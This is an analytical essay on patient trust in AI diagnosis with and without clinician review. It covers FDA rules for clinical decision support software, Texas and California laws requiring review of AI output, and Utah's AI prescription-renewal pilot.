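In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that people trusted advice credited to a doctor and an AI together no more than advice credited to AI alone. This is evidence against the idea that a doctor's involvement reassures people. The researchers ran one experiment with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and another with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone read the same answers to patients' questions about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Only the label differed, crediting the answers to a doctor, an AI, or both.

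Participants rated the doctor's advice as more reliable and more empathetic than the AI's. They rated the joint advice below the doctor's too, and no better than the AI's. In the second experiment they were also less willing to follow advice if they believed AI had a part in it. (ChatGPT had in fact drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them, so the joint label was the true one.)

These experiments are the most direct evidence against the idea that a human check makes AI acceptable. In the second experiment, the joint label described a chatbot's answer that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented, which is clearly human review. But the differences were small, at under a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment, and the label did not significantly change how many people saved a link to the platform. The questions were also fairly routine and involved no scans,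 so participants may have seen little for a reviewer to correct.

It probably also matters that each participant saw only one label. When people compare the options directly, they tend to prefer a doctor and AI together. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, covers nine studies in which most patients preferred doctors who use AI for support. In one of them, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over both a doctor alone and AI alone.

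People may still think less of doctors who mention using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 on a five-point scale when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 when it said that the doctor used AI for administrative work, and 3.16 when it said that the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Participants also rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, Chen and Cui reported a similar result from 1,762 American adults. Trust was highest when a description of a doctor said that she did not use AI, and lowest when it said that she used it extensively.

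Both of these experiments compare a doctor who uses AI with one who doesn't. Someone who would rather doctors didn't use AI can still prefer reviewed AI to unreviewed AI. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Juravle and others in which people trusted an AI's diagnosis more after a human doctor had confirmed it, but an AI's confirmation added little to their trust in a human's diagnosis.

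Robertson and colleagues tested a doctor's involvement in another way. Half of their respondents read that their primary care doctor would explain the results and work them into her own opinion. The other half read that they would get the diagnosis and instructions through an online portal. To the researchers' surprise, the doctor's promise did not make the AI clinic more popular. However, she made the same promise about the human specialist's results, so respondents would have had her help whether they chose the AI or the specialist. The finding counts against the idea that a doctor's involvement overcomes a distrust specific to AI, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to her involvement.

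### Distrust in general and a tool in particular

Acceptance of AI diagnosis rises when pollsters mention human review, perhaps partly because they are then describing the AI's job more concretely. In Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026), Michael Sobolev says he was surprised by the gap between what people said about AI in general and how they felt about a real example. He and Patrycja Sleboda had reported at a conference in December 2025 that 17% of respondents trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems.

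Sobolev and Sleboda (2025), in *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT*, report a slightly lower figure, with 15.1% of 10,035 American adults surveyed in 2024 trusting an AI's diagnosis at least as much as an expert's. People who had used programs like ChatGPT had 90% higher odds of saying so than people who had not heard of them or were unsure.

In a second survey, 713 of the respondents read about software that finds precancerous changes in photographs of the cervix. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its potential to help humanity at 3.71 on average, their excitement at 3.32, their trust at 3.18 and their fear at 2.54. These ratings are favorable, though trust is barely above the midpoint. They don't show that trust rose, because only the first survey asked people to compare AI with an expert.

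Sobolev and Sleboda interpret the gap as support for AI that informs clinicians rather than replacing them. But the description people read did not mention a clinician, so if it improved their opinion, it did so without offering a human check.

### How much accuracy people would give up

A conjoint experiment can compare how much a human check and a more accurate AI each affect patients' acceptance. Respondents choose between, or rank, packages whose features vary independently, and the researchers calculate how much each feature affects the choice. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 3,000 American adults. Respondents imagined visiting a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, where an AI would make the initial diagnosis from a photograph. They made six choices,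 each between two versions of the visit. The versions differed in the AI's performance, whether a clinician was present, who had approved or certified the AI, and what data its makers had trained it on.

A clinician's presence made respondents 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. That effect was larger than FDA approval's (11.1 points) and nearly as large as that of improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to about as good as one (19.1 points). An AI better than a specialist raised the chance by 32.5 points compared with the worst AI, the largest effect in the study.

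Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, reports an experiment in which 340 American patients compared labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Some labels said that the patient's healthcare provider had verified the result. Verification increased acceptance somewhat more than high performance did, but increased trust slightly less. It raised acceptance by 30 points among people aged 55 and over, compared with 13 or 14 points in the younger age groups. It also mattered more to people who were at most somewhat familiar with AI (25 points) than to those who knew it very well (10 points).

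*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) describes a British study that asked readers of an eye charity's newsletter to rank ways of deciding whether a patient needed more treatment. The options differed in their error rate, how quickly they gave a result, whether a human or an AI read the scan first, and whether anyone checked it. The study scored each feature's desirability on a scale with no natural unit.

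| Experiment | Gain from a human check | Gain from a better AI or fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bracic and colleagues, choice of visit | 18.4 points | 19.1 points (worse than a general practitioner to equal); 32.5 points (worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist) |
| Zhu, acceptance | 17.9 points | 14.9 points (low to high performance) |
| Zhu, trust | 15.5 points | 16.6 points (low to high performance) |
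| Clinton and colleagues, desirability | 2.55 | 1.79 (error rate from 20% to 5%) |

These figures imply that people would give up a good deal of accuracy for a human check, but only up to a point. If the effects in Bracic and colleagues' study simply add up, an AI that matches a general practitioner scores higher with a clinician present (37.5 points) than an AI that outperforms a specialist does without one (32.5). But an AI that is worse than a general practitioner scores lower, even with a clinician present (18.4), than a specialist-level AI alone (24.8). These sums are rough, because the researchers estimated each feature's average effect and did not test particular combinations.

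The average scores in Clinton and colleagues' study suggest that people would give up even more accuracy for a human check, preferring a 20% error rate with a human checker to a 5% error rate without one. I would not rely heavily on this result because it has little other support, only 181 people completed the task, they had volunteered for it, and many found the ranking difficult.

 The study's own measure of importance puts the error rate and the check about level.

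Surprisingly, Clinton and colleagues found that respondents valued an AI checker almost as much as a human one (0.74 against 0.90, with no check at −1.65). Worries about uniqueness, accountability or the doctor-patient relationship would all be reasons to prefer the human. These respondents seem to have wanted a second look at the scan, whether by a human or an AI, although they often commented that a human should make the final decision.

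Greater accuracy can also lead people to accept an AI without a human check. In three of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people chose between a human provider and an AI for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reexamined the results and pointed out that whenever the AI was more accurate, people on average preferred it. They liked a more accurate AI less than a human with the same advantage, but accuracy affected their preferences two to three times as much as whether the provider was an AI. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always reject AI, only that people weigh their resistance against other considerations, such as cost and performance.

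### Whether people expect the reviewer to catch errors

Some people want a check because they expect it to catch errors. In *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, respondents worried that mistakes would go undetected if AI worked alone. Many also said that humans make mistakes, and thought that humans and AI together would make fewer.

The conjoint results fit this belief only if people have a high opinion of reviewers. Suppose Clinton and colleagues' respondents took the error rate to be the rate before the check. A checker would then have to catch more than three-quarters of the errors, and add none, to bring a 20% error rate below 5%. Someone who believed that would happen could sensibly prefer the less accurate reading with a check. But a respondent who expected the checker to catch half the errors would be choosing a 10% error rate over 5%, and would need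 another reason to want the check.

Bracic and colleagues' design suggests a way to test whether patients value a clinician because she corrects the AI. If they do, her presence should matter less when the AI is better than a specialist, since she has fewer errors to find and is more likely to be wrong when she disagrees. If they want her for her company or her accountability, her presence should matter about as much as it does with a less accurate AI. The published averages combine all levels of AI performance, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

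Bracic, Zhu and Clinton and their colleagues varied the AI's performance or the error rate, but they did not tell respondents how often a clinician corrects the AI's mistakes, so their results do not show whether people would still want the check if they knew. A more direct test would describe the same AI to everyone, tell one group that the reviewer catches 80% of its errors and another that the reviewer catches 20%, and include a third group with no reviewer.

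Existing results give some reason to expect acceptance to drop if the reviewer catches only one error in five, because people respond strongly to information about accuracy when they get it. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were almost as happy when they could adjust the model very slightly as when they could adjust it more, so patients may still want a reviewer who catches few errors.

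## When federal law relies on the clinician's own judgment

In 2016 the US Congress reduced regulation of some diagnostic software by removing it from the legal definition of a medical device, on condition that a clinician can check what it recommends. Makers can sell this software without the FDA's permission, and the agency does not review its accuracy. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians will check the recommendations, but the law does not require them to.

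### The four criteria of the Cures Act

The 21st Century Cures Act excluded five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. Four have little to do with diagnosis, such as programs for hospital administration, healthy living and data storage, according to an FDA summary. The fifth is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies this exclusion to each function of a product separately, so a program can have both regulated and unregulated functions.

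A function must meet four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency currently interprets them.

Under Criterion 1, the software must not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. The FDA treats any picture that software analyzes for a medical purpose as a medical image, including a holiday photo checked for skin cancer. A pattern means repeated measurements, so the software may use a single blood glucose result but not the readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

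Under Criterion 2, the software may instead use medical information such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines. A radiologist's written report qualifies, as does a summary of what a legally marketed image-reading program found, even though the scan itself does not. In both cases a person or a regulated device has already interpreted the image.

Under Criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. A program that offers a diagnosis to patients or their caregivers is a device. "Professional" covers anyone licensed to provide care, including pharmacists, practical nurses and technologists, so the person expected to check the recommendation does not have to be a doctor.

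Under criterion 4, the professional must be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

Even if software meets all four criteria, the health secretary can bring it back under regulation, after notice and a comment period, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

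### What the clinician must be able to review

Criterion 4 concerns the maker's intentions. The software must be "intended for the purpose of enabling" the professional to review the basis of its recommendations, so that "it is not the intent" that she rely primarily on them. The criterion does not require that clinicians actually review anything, so a program designed for careful review could qualify even if most of its users accepted every suggestion without checking it.

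The FDA recommends that, to meet the criterion, makers name the intended users and patients, list the information the program needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested it. They should tell the clinician how well the program performed in clinical studies and what data it relies on, so that she can judge whether her patients resemble those in the data. For each patient, the program should show anything that might undermine its recommendation, such as a missing test result.

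The FDA's examples show how much detail the agency expects. One program, which suggests treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines, passes because it shows how the patient's information matches the guidelines' criteria and whether any expected information was missing. Another uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and describe its purpose, users and outputs. It still fails because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it considered, how independent the test cases were of the training cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

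Meeting this standard is harder for software that learns from data than for software that applies a guideline. A doctor can look up a guideline and check whether the program applied it correctly, but a neural network may not use any rule she can look up. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, asked whether the Act had set a workable standard and whether software could provide explanations a doctor understands.

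As a compromise, the FDA lets a maker describe a program's general approach as machine learning, in as much detail as suits the user, if it also describes the data and the test results. But a doctor who reads that a program was right in 90% of test cases still doesn't know whether it is right about her patient. She needs reasons that apply to this patient, and they help only if they reflect how the program reached its answer. A language model can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with its output.

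### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

In a 2019 draft, the FDA distinguished software that "drives" a clinical decision from software that "informs" it. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022), the agency abandoned that approach in its final guidance of September 2022 and adopted a narrower reading of Criterion 3.

Under the 2022 reading, software failed Criterion 3 if it gave a specific diagnosis or supported an urgent decision (full transcript in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance*, 2022). A risk score for a particular disease and a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one both counted as specific outputs. The FDA justified this partly by automation bias. It thought clinicians were more likely to accept an answer without considering other evidence if it was the only one given than if it topped a list.

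The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that some companies welcomed the clarity, including Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis software. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to rescind the guidance. It wanted the exclusion to cover software that recommends a single diagnosis, and did not want urgency alone to make software a device. The FDA rejected the petition in January 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025). The agency noted that Congress had written the plural "recommendations", and argued that innovation was meaningless without assurance that the devices it produced were safe and effective.

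The FDA later relaxed some of the positions it had defended a year earlier, as the National Law Review noted. It issued the new guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the two versions and find the biggest changes under Criterion 3.

Software that gives a single recommendation still fails that criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not plan to enforce the rules for devices even though the software is legally a device. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can withdraw this discretion at any time.

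The FDA also regulates some risk scores. For example, a program may use a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to estimate the risk of future cardiovascular events. The FDA will regulate the program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It is unclear how much further in the future the predicted event must be for the program to avoid regulation.

The agency also asks for less detailed explanations under Criterion 4, and recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overloading the clinician. This may well help, since doctors are more likely to read a short explanation than a long one, but it also gives the maker more say over what they see.

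The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 and dropped the sentence about single answers. The agency still holds that urgency makes the bias worse and considers how automated the software is. It cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper on time-critical decisions. The new guidance includes no evidence that clinicians check single answers more carefully than the agency believed in 2022.

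The current text dates from January 29, 2026, when the FDA reissued the guidance with a minor correction. In September, the FDA's web page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still listed the January guidance as final. The agency's August discussion paper on generative AI did not change it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices. More guidance may follow, since Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

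### One program under the four criteria

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells her doctor she is tired and has gained weight. A program analyzes the symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results in her chart and suggests hypothyroidism, anemia and depression, in that order. Each suggestion comes with the facts for and against it, the guideline used and any test result the program could not find. If the maker also discloses how it built and tested the program, the program meets all four criteria and is not a device.

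Suppose her thyroid results leave little doubt, so the program names only hypothyroidism. In 2022 that would have made the program a regulated device. Today the FDA would probably not regulate it, because the agency's examples of software it does not regulate include a program that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable" and a professional reviews and finalizes the output. But the program itself determines whether the alternatives are improbable. If it is wrong, the doctor sees one wrong answer with nothing to prompt them to reconsider, which was the FDA's concern in 2022.

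If the same program reads an ultrasound scan of the patient's thyroid, it fails Criteria 1 and 2 and is a device, even if it produces a ranked list and a radiologist can look at the scan herself. If the radiologist reads the scan and the program works from the radiologist's report, the program can qualify for the exclusion again. The exclusion therefore doesn't closely track the clinician's ability to check the program's output. A radiologist may find it easier to check a program's reading of a scan than a family doctor would to check a ranking based on forty laboratory values.

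Finally, suppose a hospital uses a version of the program that monitors emergency patients' charts for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm. This version needs no images and its explanations are as good as before, but it fails Criteria 3 and 4 because it gives a specific diagnosis and the clinician has too little time to review the basis for it. According to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, the FDA gave the same reason in a December 2024 FAQ, though it made exceptions for software that only retrieves information such as laboratory results.

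| Version of the program | Criteria it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks diagnoses from the chart, with reasons | None | Not a device |
| Gives the only plausible diagnosis from the chart | 3 | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Ranks diagnoses from a scan | 1 and 2 | Regulated device |
| Sounds a sepsis alarm from the chart | 3 and 4 | Regulated device |

Urgency here means the urgency of the decision the software is intended for, not the clinician's workload. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the clinician has "sufficient time and training" to assess the basis of a recommendation. A doctor with fifteen seconds for each routine chart is hardly more able to check a recommendation than one in an emergency, but her software stays outside the device definition.

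### Devices that assist a clinician

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). It puts software that flags possible cardiovascular conditions, for example, in Class II (Blankenship, 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*). A maker can often get a Class II device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new category, which later products can use.

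Federal regulations separate software that helps clinicians read images by the job it does:

- Triage software alerts a clinician to a scan that may need urgent attention. It does not mark a location on the image or remove any scan from the queue.
- Detection software marks areas that may be abnormal. It does not replace the radiologist's review or recommend a diagnosis.
- Diagnostic software characterizes a finding, for instance by estimating how likely a lesion is to be cancer. The clinician still makes the diagnosis.

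Some products both detect and diagnose. In every case, the intended use assumes that a clinician reads the image.

The evidence a maker submits depends on the clinician's role. According to Ropes & Gray, the FDA distinguished the performance of the software alone from the performance of the "human-AI team" in a January 2025 draft guidance. When software is meant to help physicians read images, the agency may want to know whether they do at least as well with it as without it.

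For triage software, speed matters as well as accuracy. ContaCT, which the FDA authorized in February 2018, checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a stroke specialist when it finds one. Its maker compared the program's results on 300 scans with the findings of two neuroradiologists, and showed that it could notify a specialist sooner than the usual process. If the program misses a blockage, a radiologist still reads the scan in its usual turn, which limits the harm as long as the lack of an alert doesn't make the radiologist less careful.

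Makers of detection and diagnostic aids often submit reader studies. In these studies, several clinicians read the same cases with and without the software, and researchers compare their answers with a reference standard, such as biopsy results or an expert panel's verdict. The FDA authorized OsteoDetect, a program that finds wrist fractures on X-rays, in May 2018 after a reader study in which 24 clinicians read 200 cases. With the program, their average sensitivity rose from about 75% to 80%, and their specificity from about 89% to 91%.

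This is decent evidence that the software helps clinicians, but it doesn't show that clinicians improve on the software. To justify double-checking, a study would have to compare clinicians using the AI with the AI alone, whereas a reader study compares them with clinicians working without it. The averages can also conceal errors that the software causes. If a radiologist using the program finds twelve fractures she would otherwise have missed, but misses two she would otherwise have found, the result is a net gain of ten, even though the patients with those two fractures would have been better off without the program.

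### Devices that work without a reviewer

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It therefore had to perform well without a clinician to correct it. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the retinas of a patient with diabetes, and the program checks the images for signs of more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. If it finds them, the patient is referred to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the program recommends repeating the test in 12 months.

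Abràmoff and colleagues tested the program in 10 primary care clinics and published the results in 2018. They compared its diagnoses with those of a specialist reading center, which had more detailed images. The targets, set in advance, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the program flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%).

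The program therefore made 90 mistakes, of which 65 were false alarms and 25 were misses. An eye specialist would later examine the 65 patients with false alarms and could correct the results. The 25 patients with missed disease would hear that they could wait a year.

The FDA has since cleared at least two other autonomous tests for diabetic retinopathy, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. The disease suits autonomous testing unusually well because the program performs one narrow task using a standard photograph, and the next step is usually a referral rather than treatment.

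Chat programs are further from this kind of authorization. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics describes one partial exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation with the patient, but a fixed protocol determines what UpDoc does, and a clinician supervises it.

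### Whether a clinician who can check will check

The Cures Act exclusion is based on the assumption that a clinician who can check a recommendation will check it, or at least will not rely mainly on the software. The obvious objection is automation bias. A doctor may accept the software's answer because it is usually right, even when she has the reasons in front of her and time to read them.

The FDA accepts part of this objection, so it keeps urgent software under regulation. The industry coalition objected to automation bias as grounds for regulation. According to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, the coalition argued in its petition that the FDA was trying to regulate clinical practice, which is outside the agency's authority. Other critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with little basis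 in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

In an April 2024 letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2024), a senator asked what evidence of automation bias the FDA had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. Those were fair questions, but the exclusion's premise also needs evidence. A lack of reports would not show that patients were unharmed, because makers of excluded software, unlike device makers, do not have to report injuries to the FDA, and a doctor who wrongly trusted a program may never discover the mistake.

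Another objection is that the clinician has to judge software that no regulator has examined. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has been too cautious about some low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if their makers haven't validated them properly. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, defended the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA recommends that makers disclose their test results to clinicians, who can use them to decide how far to trust the product, but a busy doctor would struggle to discover that a maker had tested its program on the wrong patients.

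Barbara Evans, who had questioned the Act's standard with Ossorio in 2018, raised a contrasting objection in a July 2023 petition. She argued that the FDA's guidance limits the information doctors can get and so raises First Amendment concerns. The FDA replied that the output of such software is not protected speech, and that the guidance would survive constitutional review even if it were.

According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to regulate AI that academic medical centers build and use themselves, but under separate rules from those for commercial devices. That would make the amount of scrutiny a product gets depend less on its legal category.

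The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper treats clinician supervision as one factor in risk, ranking software that acts under supervision below fully autonomous software when an error would have the same consequences. It also proposes testing generative AI devices for automation bias before they reach the market, according to Innolitics. The paper drew more than 500 comments, RAPS's *GenAI* reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking risk by autonomy and consequences, but asks the FDA not to extend the framework to software outside the device definition. Under that limit, the proposed testing for automation bias would not cover the software that Congress excluded from the definition because a clinician can check it.

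## Laws that require a clinician to review AI output

Congress exempted some diagnostic software from regulation on the assumption that a clinician would check it. A few states now require that check or give clinics a reason to do it, and the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to appoint people to oversee certain medical AI. Such laws are still rare. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*, state legislators introduced more than 280 health AI bills in 2026, but only 33 became law. Many of those deal with chatbots, insurers or disclosure.

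### Texas

Texas Senate Bill 1188 is the state law that deals most directly with diagnosis. It took effect on September 1, 2025, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*. The resulting section of the Texas Statutes, *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* (2026), lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they are acting within the scope of their license, no other law forbids that use, and they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in a way that meets the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The fines are $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing one, according to Super Lawyers' *AI in Healthcare*.

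Earlier drafts of the Texas bill set a stricter duty. As introduced, the bill required practitioners to review all the information they obtained through AI to ensure its accuracy. A House committee limited the review to records, but its purpose was still to ensure that the data was "accurate and properly managed", according to the legislature's analysis of that version. Legislators later replaced the wording about accuracy with the reference to the Medical Board's standards.

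Suppose a program labels a mole benign and writes this into the patient's chart. The original bill would have required the dermatologist to make sure the label was accurate. The law as passed requires her to review the entry as she would any other medical record. Standards for medical records mostly concern whether a record is complete and legible, and such a record can still contain the wrong diagnosis. It is also unclear whether she has to review anything if the program only marks an image on her screen and she writes the report herself.

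The three conditions in the Texas statute do not specify when providers must review AI output, although Super Lawyers sensibly tells readers that providers must do so before relying on it.

### California

California's AB 3030 encourages clinicians to review AI output but doesn't require it. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. It applies when a clinic uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to a Future of Privacy Forum (2024) chart of the law. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the rules, according to California Legislature's *California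 AB 3030* (2024).

A clinic that uses AI to draft a letter about a patient's biopsy can therefore either send the letter with the disclaimer, or have a nurse or doctor read it first and leave the disclaimer out. The patient is entitled to a human check or a notice that AI wrote the letter, but not both. Most people in Pew's survey wanted to know when AI was involved in their diagnosis, so many of them would presumably want the notice even if a nurse or doctor had read the letter. The exception applies even if the provider who reads the letter never looks at the biopsy report.

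In 2026 California added a broader law, AB 1979. The governor signed it on September 30, according to California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*, and Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Like the Texas bill, it was weakened before it passed. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision support software, and that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment when reviewing and approving" decisions based on it. By July, according to the board, the bill only required them to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability to exercise" that judgment.

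The change matters because a clinician can have an ability without using it. A hospital would have broken the April version if its doctors approved the software's suggestions without thinking. Under the July wording, which the final law appears to keep, the hospital probably complies if it gives doctors the time and authority to disagree. This is close to the federal exemption for decision support, which also depends on what the clinician is able to do.

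In its *AB 1979 Oppose Unless Amended Assembly Floor Alert*, the California Hospital Association reasonably objected that the stricter duty would require hospitals to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on the software, even though only the clinicians could control that. The association became neutral after legislators amended the bill.

AB 1979 also bars clinics from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, and licensing boards can seek court orders to enforce the rules, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979*. The ban seems to rule out a program that diagnoses patients entirely on its own. How it applies to the autonomous eye tests the FDA has authorized may depend on whether screening for a disease counts as such a function.

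California Legislature's *CA AB2575*, a companion bill to AB 1979, would have given clinicians a clearer power to override AI software. It would have required clinics to tell staff that they could do so whenever their professional judgment, the standard of care or the law called for it. The governor vetoed the bill on the same day that he signed AB 1979. Hospitals had opposed it because it would have stopped them from disciplining a worker for an override even if the patient was harmed, according to California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*.

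### Other states and the federal challenge

Several states restrict what AI may do in health care but don't require anyone to review its output. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a Delaware law that bars any nonhuman entity from holding a license as a doctor or nurse, and a Maine law that bars mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions. More than a dozen states have rules for AI in insurers' coverage decisions, according to *AI health insurance laws* (RISE, 2026). Colorado, for example, forbids a denial on medical grounds based solely on AI output unless a clinician or other qualified professional has reviewed it (*HB26-1139*, Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

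The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to HMP Global. Manatt Health's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026) also lists a proposed Great American AI Act and the Justice Department's involvement in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI over a Colorado law.

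None of this repeals the laws in Texas or California, because an executive order cannot strike down a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. A future federal statute might displace these laws, depending on its wording, but states have long regulated the practice of medicine and could argue that requiring doctors to review records is part of that role. California enacted AB 1979 nine months after the order.

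### Utah's pilot for prescription renewals

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals under an arrangement in which doctors check every case at first and fewer later. Renewal is not diagnosis, though the program has to assess whether a patient's condition has changed. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive regulations so that companies can try out AI products. State and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has a separate agreement with the company Dentacor that covers diagnosis of specific dental conditions, according to the National Law Review.

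The company, Doctronic, runs a health chatbot. Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the company's signed contract with the state. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The service launched in January 2026.

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The program compares the prescription with a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists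 can ask for a doctor at any point.

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctors review prescriptions before patients receive them only in the first phase. After that, they audit the program's decisions afterwards, and a patient may have taken the wrong pills by the time anyone looks at her case. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor whose only involvement is to be the named prescriber, so a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who had never seen the case.

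The agreement gives the review thresholds in terms of patients, and so does *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, an article from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Medical Economics (2026), however, reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would mean many more reviews.

These thresholds are based on the number of patients, not accuracy. The company must report how often its doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the program must demonstrate "consistent safety" first, which leaves the decision to the state's judgment.

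In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

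A second doctor examined the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That figure is a little high because the company seeks a second opinion only after a disagreement, which can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the same rates held for the 1,000 patients in the second phase, with one request each, the AI would approve about 720 renewals. About 22 of them would go to the pharmacy even though neither doctor would have found them appropriate on the information available.

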